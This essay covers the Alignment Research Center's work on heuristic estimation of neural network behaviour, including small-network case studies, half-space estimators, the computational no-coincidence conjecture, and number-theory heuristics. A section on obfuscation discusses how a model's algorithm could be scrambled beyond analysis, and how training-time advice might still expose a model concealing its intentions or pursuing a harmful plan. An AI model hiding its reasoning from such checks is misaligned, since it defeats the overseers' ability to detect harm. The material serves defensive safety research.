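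Ezeunala worked on the Hermite coefficients of GELU, a non-linear function that many language models use. Chen and Sklar contributed to *AlgZoo*, for which ARC trained very small networks and tried to explain them completely. One family of networks takes a list of numbers and finds the position of the second-largest. The smallest network in this family has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

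Explaining that error rate takes little more than school algebra and plane geometry. The two inputs are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Lines from the origin divide the plane into regions, and in each region the network compares a multiple of one input with a multiple of the other. The network would make no mistakes if the two multipliers were equal everywhere, but in two regions they differ by about one part in 2,048. This puts the network's dividing line slightly off the true diagonal, and the network gets the points in the thin wedges between the two lines wrong. The wedges make up about 1 part in 2π × 2,048 of the plane, or roughly 1 in 13,000.

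Larger networks are much harder to analyse. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis of a network with 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. Letters from Sklar led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time. Chen trained and first analysed a network with 432 parameters. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC said it would regard matching the accuracy of random sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

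### Did a matching field matter?

The May 2026 notes name the person who wrote up each method, so they allow a rough comparison between the researchers' fields and the problems they worked on. *AlgZoo* doesn't belong to any established specialism, but some of the problems in the notes do, such as #3-SAT, a classic problem in theoretical computer science. Yet the two methods for #3-SAT in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* come from notes by Wilson Wu, whose background is in interpretability, and by Winer, a physicist. Winer's method simulates random walks to estimate products of functions of true-or-false variables. Lecomte, the complexity theorist, co-wrote the post but did not write up any of its four sets of notes.

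That evidence is limited, because writing up a method is different from inventing it and eight people shared the credit for the post. Lecomte may have supplied the central idea in conversation, or may have been busy with another project. But at least ARC did not reserve problems for people with degrees in the matching field.

The notes also suggest why a match was often unnecessary. All the problems ask for the average of a long product of random factors, and ARC handled most of them by the steps that work for half-spaces. It multiplied in one factor, simplified the result, and went on to the next. The hard part is deciding what to discard at each simplification, and the post proposes keeping whatever is most likely to matter for the remaining factors. After framing the problem this way, the researchers described the solution as a straightforward application of linear algebra, which every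 mathematician, physicist and theoretical computer scientist learns as an undergraduate. They used specialist knowledge later, to work out the details for each problem. ARC's method still falls further behind sampling for the permanent, where the symmetry was awkward, than in the other cases.

ARC's more conceptual work also uses standard university mathematics. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is about whether a heuristic estimator should obey a version of a standard theorem of probability. According to the theorem, a person's current estimate should equal the estimate they expect to have after learning more. If someone expects a further argument to raise their estimate from 90 to 95, their estimate should already be 95. Any graduate in mathematics or statistics is likely to know this theorem. The paper's contribution was the idea that it could serve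 as a requirement on estimators.

Li was a doctoral student in computational complexity under Aaronson, with a first degree from Peking University. According to Li, he had two projects as a visitor at ARC in the summer of 2025. One, in his own field, was to build a foundation in complexity theory for the matching sampling principle. The other was to develop and test methods for detecting unusual behaviour in small recurrent networks, which is outside his field. His CV links the second project to *AlgZoo* but lists no publication from the first. One summer is limited evidence, and foundations usually take longer than experiments, but his visit does show that someone whose background closely matches one of ARC's questions could be useful on another.

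Matolcsi's difficulty seems to have been outside any branch of mathematics. He worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, according to *ARC's research agenda*, and then published a long critique. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he writes that after more than a year, either ARC's direction was fundamentally unsound or he was still misunderstanding some of the basics. Either way, he thinks his 15 months there were not productive. ARC recommended the critique to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

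He was unsure what the research was supposed to achieve and whether it could achieve it. His account is relevant to hiring because further study of number theory or physics would not have settled that doubt. This is consistent with ARC's criteria for fellows, which rank interest in its wider agenda above any specialism. When ARC leaves a goal partly undefined, someone who does not share its picture of the goal may struggle to judge which mathematics is worth doing.

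### What the count leaves out

The count covers only people ARC accepted, and ARC has not published how many people applied from each field, so its staff lists can't show which training gives an applicant the best odds. As a hypothetical example, if 200 computer scientists and 10 physicists had applied, and ARC had accepted four computer scientists and one physicist, computer science would be the larger group, but a physicist would have had five times the chance of success.

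Personal contacts may also explain part of the pattern. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit in December 2025, made at the invitation of Winer, then a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study. Li's adviser, Aaronson, co-wrote a 2025 paper on a formal version of the no-coincidence principle. Christiano trained in a theoretical branch of computer science, and founders often hire from the circles they know. ARC's notices also compared its daily work to research in theoretical computer science, which would have encouraged people from that field to apply.

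It is hard to tell whether computer scientists are numerous because their methods suit the problems, because they recognised their own field in the advertisement, or because they knew somebody who already worked there. The fields of only eight of the fifteen people are known, so a single friendship could account for a noticeable share of the total.

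## What did theoretical computer science contribute?

ARC's papers and posts only partly show whether computer scientists' methods suited its problems. ARC took most of its ways of stating a problem from theoretical computer science. These specify what an estimator receives, how long the estimator may run, and whether it must succeed on every network or only on typical ones. The field supplied fewer of the formulas ARC's researchers use to calculate estimates.

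### The researchers and their earlier work

Eric Neyman's earlier research was probably the closest to heuristic estimation. According to his personal page, he did his doctorate at Columbia under Tim Roughgarden and wrote a thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), on reasoning about uncertainty when information, communication or computing power is limited. Heuristic estimation is an extreme case of this, because the quantity has a definite value and is uncertain only because computing power is limited. The ninth chapter of the thesis is about estimating mathematical quantities by deduction and builds on the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, so his work with ARC also shaped his doctorate.

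Victor Lecomte studied circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that no circuit below a certain size can compute a given function. On his own page, Lecomte writes that he finished his Stanford doctorate under Li-Yang Tan in 2025 and had been moving since 2023 towards more useful subjects, including learning theory and algorithms. According to a forum profile, Lecomte had already visited ARC in summer 2022. With Christiano, Hilton and Xu, he wrote *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. (A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.)

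Christiano's doctorate at Berkeley was also on learnability. The standard guarantees of statistical learning theory hold only when new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and ARC worries about what models do when that condition fails. A learning theorist would know what those guarantees don't cover, but this link between Christiano's training and ARC's agenda is only an inference.

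Three university researchers also worked on these questions. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University co-wrote ARC's 2024 paper on how an estimator's guesses should change as it receives more arguments. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin studied one of ARC's conjectures with John Dunbar. Daniel Reichman's contribution is harder to trace, because he did not co-write any of ARC's main estimation papers from 2022, 2024 or 2026.

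### Circuits as a test case

Christiano and colleagues proposed Boolean circuits as a simple setting in which to study heuristic estimators. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that perform operations such as AND, OR and NOT on bits. Consider the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each inner AND outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an average output of 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The estimate is too low because x₂ appears in both inner ANDs, and a heuristic argument could correct it by accounting for this.

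Circuits can also express very hard questions. For example, the Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider a circuit that takes inputs k, p, q, a and b and outputs 1 when p + q = 2k and a × b equals neither p nor q. The conjecture is equivalent to saying that for every k above 1, there are p and q above 1 for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1. A good theory of estimation for circuits would therefore apply to a great deal of mathematics.

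ARC also borrowed the comparison between an estimator and a proof checker. Logicians judge a proof checker by two exact standards: soundness, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false, and completeness, meaning that everything true in the relevant sense has a proof it accepts. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* matches each part of a proof checker with a part of an estimator, but in place of soundness and completeness it has only a list of desirable properties, and researchers have not settled on that list.

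### Testing a proposed standard

Lincoln, Christiano, Hilton, Neyman and Xu tried to add to that list. They started from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this principle uses the estimator's predictions of its own later estimates. They saw that an estimator could pass this test without being any good at estimation, by detecting any question about its later estimates and repeating its current one.

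They therefore tried a standard without self-reference, called accuracy. An estimator is accurate if its errors over a chosen collection of similar problems are uncorrelated with certain easily computed predictors. Suppose the quantity is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers that average zero, and the estimator always answers 3b. Its errors average zero, but each error is 2a, which anyone who knows a can predict, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a.

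The five researchers tested this standard on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. They proved that finding an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix. They found an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with all positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided these negative answers but was not accurate. They concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right standard, and they had no replacement for it.

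### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman gives the example of the digits of π. Nobody has proved that every digit is equally common, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find an explanation.

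Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, uses an example from computer science. A reversible circuit turns N bits into N bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it shuffles the 2ᴺ possible strings. Computer scientists conjecture that even fairly small circuits with randomly chosen gates behave like random shuffles. Only one of the (2ᴺ)! possible shuffles is the identity, which leaves every string unchanged, so the heuristic chance that a random circuit computes it is 1/(2ᴺ)!. That is 1 in 40,320 for 3 bits, and for 10 bits the denominator has more than 2,600 digits.

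Such a result would be hard to attribute to chance. It might occur because the second half of the circuit undoes the first half, gate by gate. ARC believes that some reason like this always exists, and wanted to state this belief precisely enough that someone could refute it.

ARC's first attempt used circuits with a single output bit and treated an output that is always 1 as the coincidence. Its researchers found two problems. A checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept it if they all gave 1, without any explanation. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so a constant output is no coincidence. They then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling could no longer settle the question, because an all-zero output might exist but be too rare to find. However, these random circuits still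 did not behave like random functions. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits solve that problem too.

The final version concerns reversible circuits on 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

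or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of text, called an advice string, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice string makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because any input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The advice could simply be a note that the circuit flips every bit.

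The 99% separates the conjecture from a claim about proofs. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, or roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, a short proof shows this. Most complexity theorists doubt that. ARC's checker may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, and in some cases it has to. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the heuristic chance that it has the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property for no further reason, so the checker may have to accept on that evidence alone.

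Small coincidences happen all the time, so the principle must exclude them. Hilton proposes doing this using the length of each coincidence's description. About 1,000 possibilities have 10-bit descriptions, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Under the principle, such coincidences need a reason only if they happen much more often than that.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC has experimented with small reversible circuits, and when someone suggested a way to produce counterexamples, Neyman replied that the resulting small circuits had the property for very obvious reasons. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which gives critics more claims to try to refute. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot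 be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. ARC's researchers have also found that other researchers disagree about the underlying intuition. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction.

Reversible circuits still differ greatly from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks to replace them. They showed that a wide, deep random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function (the fixed non-linear step between layers) is non-linear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers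 with zero, doesn't meet this condition because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. With ReLU, each layer makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. Subtracting the average from the function fixes this. For networks that meet the condition, Dunbar and Aaronson suggest a new coincidence, in which no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

### Worst cases and advice

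Computer scientists distinguish algorithms that work on typical cases from algorithms that work on every case. The distinction matters to ARC because random networks are typical cases, while a trained network is the product of a long search and may be very atypical. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's thinking, describes three goals: to match sampling on random cases, on the worst cases given the best possible advice, and on trained cases given advice that a program learns during training.

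Random networks need no advice because they have no special structure to point out. For other networks, the Alignment Research Center limits the advice to roughly the length of the network's weights. The practical reason is that a program has to learn the advice alongside the network. The other reason is the no-coincidence principle, under which an object with far more structure than its length could hold would be an outrageous coincidence.

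ARC's researchers also had to decide whether the estimator should check its advice. In the conjecture about circuits, the checker must reject false advice on 99% of random circuits. In the matching sampling principle, ARC lets the estimator use advice without checking it. Suppose a training program tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. That output is the result of the search, and nothing inside the network explains it. Someone who watched the search could report this but could not give a short proof of it from the network alone. To require checkable advice, ARC would have to let the estimator run longer by a factor of about the number of weights, which it considers too long.

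### Why obfuscation is a threat

The identity circuit also shows how somebody might hide the reason a circuit behaves as it does. A programmer could build a circuit whose second half undoes its first half, then replace small groups of gates with different gates that have the same joint effect. Enough replacements may leave no visible trace of the two halves. The circuit still computes the identity, but a person who sees only the final version may never work out why.

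Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling obfuscation. The version that concerns the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In his post for ARC, Winer says that most cryptographers believe it is possible, and that it could apply to the algorithm inside a neural network. He thinks that if somebody had scrambled a model's weights this way, the usual analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Dunbar and Aaronson make the same point about the worst case, citing the paper on backdoors by Christiano, Lecomte, Hilton and Xu.

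The no-coincidence principle could still be true despite this, because the original circuit and a record of the replacements would together make a fairly short explanation, which a checker could confirm by repeating the replacements. Obfuscation does threaten Christiano's riskier bet, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. A programmer can easily scramble a program in a way that may be practically impossible for anyone else to undo.

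ARC hopes to solve this by recording what a model learns during training, much as somebody present during the scrambling could write down each replacement as it happens. Each time the model picks up a new fact, a program would add that fact to the estimator's advice. In Winer's example, a model learns before people do that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, and it uses this fact in a harmful plan. The estimator would have the same knowledge and could include the harm in its estimate. The program that writes the advice may use about as much computing power as the training itself. Using exactly as much would double the total computing power, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

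It is unclear whether ordinary training ever produces an algorithm hidden this well, since nobody designs it to do so. ARC plans for the possibility because it wants methods that would work even on a model that was concealing its intentions. ARC's conjectures and hardness results described here do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. They are therefore unaffected by OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

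### Two half-spaces

ARC's work on half-spaces shows how an estimate improves on the presumption of independence. A half-space here is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and its unit normal is the arrow of length one that points into it at right angles to the boundary. In one example, two half-spaces have unit normals whose inner product is 0.1, so the arrows are about 84° apart, and the problem is to estimate the chance that a random direction lies in both half-spaces.

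Each half-space contains half of all directions, so if the two were independent, a random direction would be in both with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. But the arrows point slightly the same way, so a direction in one half-space is a little more likely to be in the other.

We can quantify this with a Hermite expansion. We can choose the random direction by drawing a vector with independent Gaussian entries, since its length does not matter. Its inner products with the two normals, z₁ and z₂, are standard Gaussian variables with correlation 0.1. The direction lies in both half-spaces when z₁ and z₂ are both positive, so we need the average of h(z₁)h(z₂), where h(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

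The expansion writes h as a sum of multiples of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian, so we can find each multiple separately:

1. The constant term is the average of h(z), which is 1/2.
2. The multiple of z is the average of z × h(z), which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
3. The multiple of z² − 1 is zero.

To combine the two expansions, we can use an identity that appears in the paper by Dunbar and Aaronson. If z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, the nth polynomial in z₁ times the mth polynomial in z₂ averages zero unless n = m, in which case it averages n!ρⁿ. All the cross terms disappear, which leaves

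1/4 + ρ/(2π) + ρ³/(12π) + …

For ρ = 0.1, the first-degree correction is 0.1/(2π), or 0.01592, so the estimate becomes 0.26592. The exact value is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π) = 0.26594. Plane geometry gives the same value, because in the plane of the two arrows, the directions that lie in both half-spaces form a wedge of 95.74°, which is 0.26594 of a full circle.

One correction therefore removes nearly all of the error. Sampling would need about 275 million random directions for its typical error to be this small. The correction works less well when the half-spaces are more alike:

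| Estimate | Inner product 0.1 | Inner product 0.5 | Inner product 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.25000 | 0.25000 | 0.25000 |
| With first-degree correction | 0.26592 | 0.32958 | 0.40915 |
| Exact value | 0.26594 | 0.33333 | 0.50000 |

Random unit vectors in a space of many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In n dimensions their inner product is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. Similarly, the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network shrinks as the network widens. Wu and colleagues found that they could safely drop the later terms for such pairs, but they had to treat a neuron paired with itself separately. That case resembles the last column of the table.

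### Many half-spaces

With many half-spaces, correcting each pair is not enough, because three or more can overlap in ways that can't be seen in any single pair. Multiplying out all the expansions would produce far too many terms, so ARC's algorithm simplifies its polynomial after each half-space. ARC calls this a deduction–projection estimator because it alternates steps of the real calculation (deductions) with simplifications (projections). Gabriel Wu (2025), a former ARC intern, introduced this family of methods in his Harvard thesis for a joint degree in computer science and mathematics. Including him, nine of the fifteen people have a known field of study.

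The error tolerance ε determines how much detail the algorithm keeps. The Alignment Research Center sets the polynomial's degree d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.01, both 100² and 1/ε² are 10,000, so the polynomial has degree 2. It has about 5,000 coefficients, while sampling with the same tolerance would use 10,000 random directions. If ε is 0.1, sampling would use only 100 directions, and the polynomial has degree 1.

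Low-degree polynomials are a good choice because the remaining half-spaces are random. According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the most important part the algorithm discards limits the possible error. ARC could work out which parts matter most for half-spaces because random normals are equally likely to point in any direction, and this symmetry makes the linear algebra manageable.

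For k half-spaces, the algorithm's running time grows as k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. The algorithm takes no longer than sampling unless the tolerance ε is below about 2^(−√n), which is about one in a thousand in 100 dimensions. The guarantee covers the average error over random sets of half-spaces, so the algorithm could still be inaccurate on a particular set.

The problem is equivalent to finding how often all the neurons in a single random ReLU layer are active at once. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for normals that favour some directions over others, except in some cases where only one direction is special. It also had none for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted, which would be closer to a trained network.

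### What the field could not supply

Theoretical computer science gave ARC precise questions about circuits, which carry bits. To describe the continuous, often nearly Gaussian values in a neural network, the researchers needed probability. They use Hermite expansions to represent the activation functions and cumulants to track how far a layer's values depart from a Gaussian. Wu and colleagues credit the covariance formula behind the half-space correction to earlier work, unrelated to ARC's conjectures, on how uncertainty passes through a network.

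Dunbar and Aaronson also relied on physics. Their result uses a perturbative expansion, which starts from a case with an exact solution, here an infinitely wide network, and adds small corrections for finite width. They took the expansion from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, and ignored corrections smaller than about 1/n for a network of width n. This approximation is normal in physics, but a complexity theorist would usually want a proof that the missing terms stay small. Dunbar and Aaronson had to assume this for very deep networks.

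## What did number theory contribute?

Number theorists, too, often rely on estimates that they cannot prove. Many of ARC's clearest examples of heuristic arguments come from number theory, though ARC has recruited very few number theorists. Most of the examples are from analytic number theory, which uses calculus and averages to study how the primes are distributed. ARC's one known number theorist trained in algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers.

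### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, is unproved. Christiano and colleagues open their 2022 paper by estimating how many pairs lie below a number N, an example they take from a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao.

The prime number theorem implies that about one in every ln N numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, that is about one in 13.8. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/ln²N, and we would expect N/ln²N = 5,239 such pairs. The true count is 8,169, so this estimate is 36% too low.

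Part of the error comes from small divisors. When x is odd, x + 2 is odd as well, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random. For each prime p, we can compare the true chance that p divides neither number with the chance under independence:

| Prime p | True chance | Chance under independence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 |
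| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 |

Each odd prime lowers the estimate slightly because it cannot divide both x and x + 2, so it rules out more pairs than it would under independence. The corrections for all primes, including 2, multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 6,917.

The rest of the error comes from using one density for the whole range. Smaller numbers are prime more often. Near 1,000, about one number in 6.9 is prime. If we instead integrate the local density 1/ln²t over the range, the estimate becomes 8,248, only 1% too high. Christiano and colleagues leave this correction out because it becomes negligible as N grows, but at one million it raises the estimate by 19%.

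Proofs are still far from the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. As Stadlmann (2026) explains in *Bounded gaps between primes*, mathematicians have known only since Yitang Zhang's work in 2013 that some fixed gap between consecutive primes occurs infinitely often. Zhang proved that there is such a gap below 70 million, and later work lowered the bound to 246. Within a few days in 2026, Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240, the company Axiom Math to 212 and, on 3 September, OpenAI to 186, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026).

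### How an argument is overturned

The same reasoning fails badly for prime pairs of the form x and x + 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet assuming independence again gives 5,239 pairs below one million and implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many. For these pairs, the table's correction factor for the prime 2 is zero.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. They expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but would not be very surprised to find none or several (there are four). The second is defeasibility, the possibility that somebody will find a reason for two events to be related. The probability of 1 took account only of chance, and not of the possibility that someone would notice that every second number is even.

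Tao's blog post gives two rules. His "basic heuristic" is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. His "advanced heuristic" is to treat events as independent after accounting for the known cause of a correlation, if we suspect no other. The correction for small divisors follows the second rule. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general framework that would include both rules unchanged.

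It can take much more work to find the missing reason. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. To estimate the number of solutions for a given a, with b no larger than a, we can look at the whole numbers between aⁿ and 2aⁿ:

1. There are aⁿ numbers in this range.
2. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ.
3. About (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are perfect nth powers.
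4. If the two properties are independent, the expected number with both is (2^(1/n) − 1)/aⁿ⁻².

Adding this up over all a gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. For n = 3, each term is about 0.26/a and the sum grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions, though only about three with numbers up to a million.

Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions for n = 3. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues describe the formula as far from obvious, though much easier to find than a proof of the full theorem.

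In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. A simple heuristic argument predicts infinitely many but very rare solutions, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Cramér's model and the survey of open problems

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x above 2 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, it is probably true of the primes. Number theorists can apply this model to many questions without inventing a new argument for each one.

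The random model of the primes ignores divisibility, so it gives too few twin primes and infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. Number theorists judge informally which questions the model suits, and Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could make this judgement. Simply letting people patch the model is risky, because they could reach any conclusion they like by choosing which fact about the primes to prove and then treating the primes as a random set that satisfies it.

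To estimate how many conjectures such arguments could support, Christiano and colleagues looked at the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. From a random sample, they estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. Cramér's model would support about 30%, and arguments like the one for Fermat's last theorem about 6%. Roughly another 40% would be supported by other kinds of argument.

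These figures are weak evidence because the three authors judged their own arguments and had no formal test that would reject a bad argument for a false conclusion. They warned readers not to take the estimates too seriously. Most of the problems they could not handle involved advanced concepts or were hard to assess without expertise in number theory, and they thought an expert could probably find arguments for more than 90%.

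Christiano and colleagues' derivation of the density of primes shows what an expert might add. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. They treat these conditions as independent, multiply the factors (1 − 1/p) for all smaller primes p, and solve for the density of primes that fits this rule. They correctly get 1/ln x. But Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that for the actual primes this product is about 0.56/ln x. Near one million, the product would imply that one number in 25 is prime, instead of one in 14. The conditions are not independent, since a number below one million cannot have two prime factors above 1,000. The derivation still works because a constant factor in the product drops out when solving for the density.

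Number theory was useful to ARC partly because mathematicians are very confident of some answers they haven't proved. A large change to the estimate for twin primes would be very surprising, so an argument that causes an estimator to change it that much is probably spurious. Christiano and colleagues planned to collect many such examples and keep a large private set for testing proposed estimators.

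They also used number theory to support the idea behind the no-coincidence principle, that surprising patterns have explanations. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Below one million, the counts are 39,322 and 39,175. Mathematicians eventually explained why. Primes and their powers together should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. This explanation depends on an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.

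### The Liouville function after the Riemann hypothesis

Winer also uses an example from number theory to illustrate a mechanistic estimate in his June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center. He averages the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2³⁰. This function is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so its value is −1.

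Winer assumes that the scores average zero and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. If the scores were independent coin flips, their total over 2³⁰ numbers would typically be about 2¹⁵, or 32,768, away from zero, so their average would be within about 0.00003 of zero. A mechanistic estimator could be that accurate by answering zero, while random sampling would need about a billion draws.

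The function also shows how extrapolation can fail. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit above 1, at least half the numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

Mathematicians have long known that the scores average zero in the limit, a statement equivalent to the prime number theorem, as Wang and Yi (2026) note in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a much more precise claim, that the total of the scores up to X grows more slowly than any power of X with an exponent above 1/2. In *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture*, Lichtman (2026) states this equivalence for the closely related Möbius function, which gives zero to any number divisible by a square larger than 1, and describes the study of the two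 functions as essentially interchangeable.

This square-root bound has been a theorem since November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Two organisations that support the proof checker Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Over long ranges, the scores therefore cancel almost as well as coin flips would. The theorem doesn't give an exact limit for the total at 2³⁰, because it leaves a constant unspecified.

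Independence of the scores is a stronger claim than a square-root bound on their total. If the scores alternate between +1 and −1, for example, their total never goes beyond 1, far inside the bound, yet each score determines the next.

In a footnote, Winer wrote that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This seems to confuse independence with the square-root bound. The usual statement of independence is Sarvadaman Chowla's 1965 conjecture that if we multiply the scores of k numbers at fixed distances from one another, such as n and n + 1, the average product tends to zero as n ranges over more and more numbers. The case k = 1 is equivalent to the prime number theorem. OpenAI proved the case k = 2 in 2026, but Lichtman wrote in November that every case with k ≥ 3 was still open.

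Even for k = 2, the proved bounds are much weaker than true independence would suggest. OpenAI's bound on the sum of the products is smaller than the trivial bound by a factor of (ln X)ᶜ, where c is about 0.00001 at best. At X = 2³⁰, ignoring constants, that factor is 1.00003. Lichtman raised the exponent to any value below 1, which makes the factor nearly 21. For independent coin flips, the factor would be about 32,768.

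None of this stops Winer from using his estimate, since a heuristic argument may rely on unproved assumptions.

### George Robinson's route to ARC and London

George Robinson started his doctoral work at Oxford in 2019, after a bachelor's and a master's degree at Cambridge. His supervisor was Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s. On his student page, Robinson gives his main interests as three areas of number theory:

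- **Iwasawa theory** studies how arithmetic properties change along an infinite sequence of number systems, each containing the one before.
- **The Langlands program** is a large set of conjectures that link number theory to the study of symmetry.
- **p-adic L-functions** are relatives of the function in the Riemann hypothesis. They use a different idea of distance, in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference.

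George Robinson's University of Oxford profile page lists his interests as algebraic number theory and arithmetic geometry, which uses geometric methods to study whole-number and fractional solutions of equations. He also taught classes in algebraic geometry, algebraic curves and Lie algebras. This training is only distantly related to estimating how many primes lie below a million.

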